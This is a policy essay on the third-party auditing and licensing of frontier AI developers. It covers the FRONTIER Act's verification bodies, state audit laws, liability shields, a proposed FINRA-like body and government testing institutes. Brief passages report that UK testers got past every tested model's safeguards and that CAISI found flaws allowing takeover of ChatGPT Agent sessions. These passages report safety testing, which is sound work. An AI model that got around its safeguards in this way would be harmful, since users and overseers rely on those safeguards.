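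With only a few IVOs, compulsory revocation could discourage officials from finding failures. The bill lets the Under Secretary write rules on corrective action for IVOs, and those rules could include milder penalties. The bill's verification section sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers but none for IVOs.

The bill has several other gaps that would help a developer that wanted a lenient regulator. It bans financial interests and results-based pay for auditors who do a separate, simpler check of whether developers follow their own safety plans. It doesn't extend those bans to the IVOs, whose judgments are more important, and leaves the Under Secretary to set their conflict-of-interest rules. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, who has no fixed term under the bill. The PCAOB's members serve staggered five-year terms, and even those gave them only limited protection.

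The obligation to hire an IVO starts a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If the Under Secretary licensed nobody, the obligation would never start. The bill sets the amount of computing power that brings a model under the law at $10^{26}$ operations, and officials could also raise this threshold but not lower it. Better training methods may let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, so officials would be more likely to need to lower the threshold than to raise it.

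The bill provides some outside checks on the licensing office. State attorneys general who sign up would see the IVOs' reports and could sue developers, which makes them a bit like the informed third party that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs and on anything that threatened their independence. These checks would make it harder for a captured Under Secretary to hide that an IVO had been captured too.

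#### The states

SB 813 is weaker because a developer can ignore it. It will mainly define what counts as a qualified auditor, which future laws could then require. But the state must develop its standards with working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which would benefit from easy standards. The state could reduce the risk that these companies weaken the standards by publishing who proposed each one and limiting how many seats companies hold.

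A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that only registered auditors may offer AI audits under the law. According to CIO Dive, the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A state can use a register to exclude bad auditors, but it can identify them only if somebody checks their work.

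Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, and it sets rules on the auditors' access and on publishing the results, as the Transparency Coalition explains. The law firm Morrison Foerster dates the first audits to 2028 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits would be more reliable if a public body inspected the auditors too.

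Connecticut is trying something closer to a regulatory market. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a multiyear pilot, according to LawAI. Virginia has ordered a study that could lead to a licensing bill in 2027. State pilots are a cheap way to learn whether licensing works, but a consumer protection department is unlikely to employ many people who can test a frontier model.

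#### The White House Accord

The six companies have promised to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that they also set a 31 January deadline for putting minimum internal standards in place, but set no deadline for the auditors to finish any work.

The companies that signed the Accord agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Desai objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a firm that sells AI audits and would profit from formal qualifications, but her criticism is right. Anthropic's deal with Accenture would probably satisfy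 the Accord, even though Accenture is one of Anthropic's largest customers.

The board committees are the most useful part. Sarbanes-Oxley also relied on independent directors, and giving them control over the auditor at least takes that control away from the managers whose work is under review. Under the Accord, the committee only oversees the auditor and receives its reports. A company serious about independence could also let the committee hire and dismiss the auditor. But directors owe their main duty to the company, and shareholders bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

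#### The European Union

European officials can evaluate a model themselves instead of relying on the evaluator its developer hires. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers were due to begin in August 2026. They make the European scheme less of a regulatory market, but they let officials check whether a private evaluation was any good.

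The code's exceptions to external evaluation are generous. A signatory can skip it for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. With so few evaluators in the field, the second exception will often apply. Signatories would be less tempted to rely on it if the AI Office kept a list of available evaluators and assigned one whenever a signatory's search failed.

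### Should certification protect developers in court?

Governments that don't want to force developers to hire a private regulator can offer them an incentive to do so, usually legal protection. The earlier version of SB 813 would have shielded a certified developer from some lawsuits over harm its models caused. Connecticut's law lets certification help a company in court without protecting it completely. Under California's final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

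The argument for legal protection is that developers need a reason to join a voluntary scheme. A developer facing unpredictable juries might pay for a thorough assessment, and make costly changes, if that reduced its legal risk. American medical device law offers a precedent. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that manufacturers of devices that have passed the strictest federal review are immune from many lawsuits. But the government does that review and, according to the court, spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application. An AI developer would get its protection by passing a review by a private company that it had chosen and paid.

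Protection also raises the value of a lenient certificate. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and victims would have a 60% chance of winning in court. Its average liability is $60 million a year, so complete protection is worth that much to it. This is far more than a regulator is likely to charge for an assessment, so the developer could afford to reward leniency well.

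A liability shield also gives developers less reason to take further precautions. If a $20 million precaution would halve the risk and save the developer $30 million in average liability, it is worth buying. Under a complete shield, it would save the developer nothing. Under a partial shield, where certification cut the victims' chance of winning to 30%, it would save $15 million, and the developer would still skip it. This wouldn't matter if the regulator required every worthwhile precaution, but part of the argument for private regulators is that nobody knows all of these in advance.

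California's final rule seems the safest of the three. A good audit can help a careful developer persuade a court, and a victim can still show that the auditor was careless or biased. If a government does offer stronger protection, it should limit that protection to developers whose regulator was assigned by a public body, and remove it from any developer that withheld evidence from the regulator.

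The FRONTIER Act offers developers nothing like this, but it protects the IVOs. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's "willful misconduct". If an IVO knowingly lied about a model that then caused $5 billion of purely financial damage, the victims couldn't recover anything from it.

Some protection from lawsuits is reasonable, because a single claim could bankrupt an organisation as small as METR, and nobody would enter the market at that risk. But investors can sue financial auditors in some circumstances, and fear of lawsuits helps keep those auditors careful. An IVO under the bill would have little to fear except losing its licence, so keeping it careful would depend even more on the Under Secretary. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability at a few years' fees and remove the cap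 for deliberate lies.

### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of overseer, a body "modelled on a federally overseen public-private partnership" or a self-regulator (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body*, 2026). His model is FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it, must belong to it and can lose the right to trade if they break its rules, and the SEC supervises it.

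Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first share new models with the proposed body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, the body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, develop tests for them, and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security.

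Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom were senior AI officials in the US government, write that within three days Bloomberg had reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing. Fortune (2026) adds that the SEC would oversee the new body because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators. That is a good legal reason, but the SEC's staff are experts in securities and would have to rely on others to judge whether a test of a biological risk was any good.

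An industry-funded body could pay competitive salaries, start work before Congress passed a law, and get developers to share test methods and accounts of near misses. The compulsory version would also be hard to leave, unlike the voluntary pools described earlier.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, failed to properly police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who had a lot of influence over it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that these dealers almost never quoted certain prices for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, which kept dealers' profit margins wide at investors' expense. The SEC investigated, and in 1996 it formally censured the association for failing to do its job.

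Outsiders could find that problem because stock prices are public. The evidence about a frontier model is mostly secret, so two academics couldn't do the same for an AI standards body. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, and none of them can do it much harm by complaining. A body with five or six members, each paying a large share of its budget, would find it much harder to punish one of them.

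Dario Amodei prefers a government agency with the power to block a model's release, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to the FAA, the aviation regulator. This would leave the decision to a public body. Amodei and Hassabis both work for companies that the new regulator would oversee, so their support is no reason to trust either plan more.

The two ideas could be combined. An industry body could develop tests and circulate warnings, while a public agency set the required outcomes and licensed and punished the private regulators. Developers shouldn't decide how much danger the public must accept or whether their own regulators stay licensed.

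### Does the government know enough to check the checkers?

A public agency can hold all the legal powers and still depend on the companies it regulates. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A House committee later criticised the resulting conflicts of interest and found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency. Officials who can't judge technical evidence themselves may approve whatever a private regulator gives them.

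This problem is worse for AI because even experts disagree about how to test it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. An official can check from a report whether a regulator ran the tests it promised, but needs much more skill to notice that the regulator chose the wrong tests.

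Britain offers the best evidence that a government can acquire this skill. By 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. It hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. This took about ten minutes of expert work on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. A body that can measure such a difference could also tell whether a private regulator's testers had tried hard enough.

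The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has also shown skill. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's staff had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within a day. The case suggests that government testers can help a developer by finding some faults that its own staff miss.

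But both institutes have worked mainly by agreement with developers, so they share some of METR's need to stay on good terms with them. A body that licensed private regulators would need its own legal right of access, at least for reinspections and after incidents.

CAISI's position has also been insecure. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that an earlier draft of the federal legislation would have had CAISI certify the IVOs. The FRONTIER Act gave that job to the Under Secretary instead.

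There is a case for separating testing from licensing. When the Commerce Department renamed CAISI in 2025, it asked the centre to help American industry and resist burdensome foreign regulation, as well as to test models. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 because the two duties conflicted. CAISI could supply testers to the licensing office without deciding who keeps a licence.

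Checking regulators takes fewer people than regulating developers directly, but some of them must be among the best in the field. The PCAOB can pay more than the civil service because it is a separate corporation. In 2025 it had about 900 staff and a budget of roughly $400 million. An AI board could be much smaller. If it cost $100 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $20 million a year.

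The FRONTIER Act charges developers a fee to cover the cost of keeping a register of them, but no fee for licensing and checking the IVOs, so Congress would have to fund that work through the ordinary budget. A compulsory levy, set by a formula that neither developers nor a hostile minister could easily change, would give the public body a better chance of hiring people who can tell when a private regulator has stopped scrutinizing developers.
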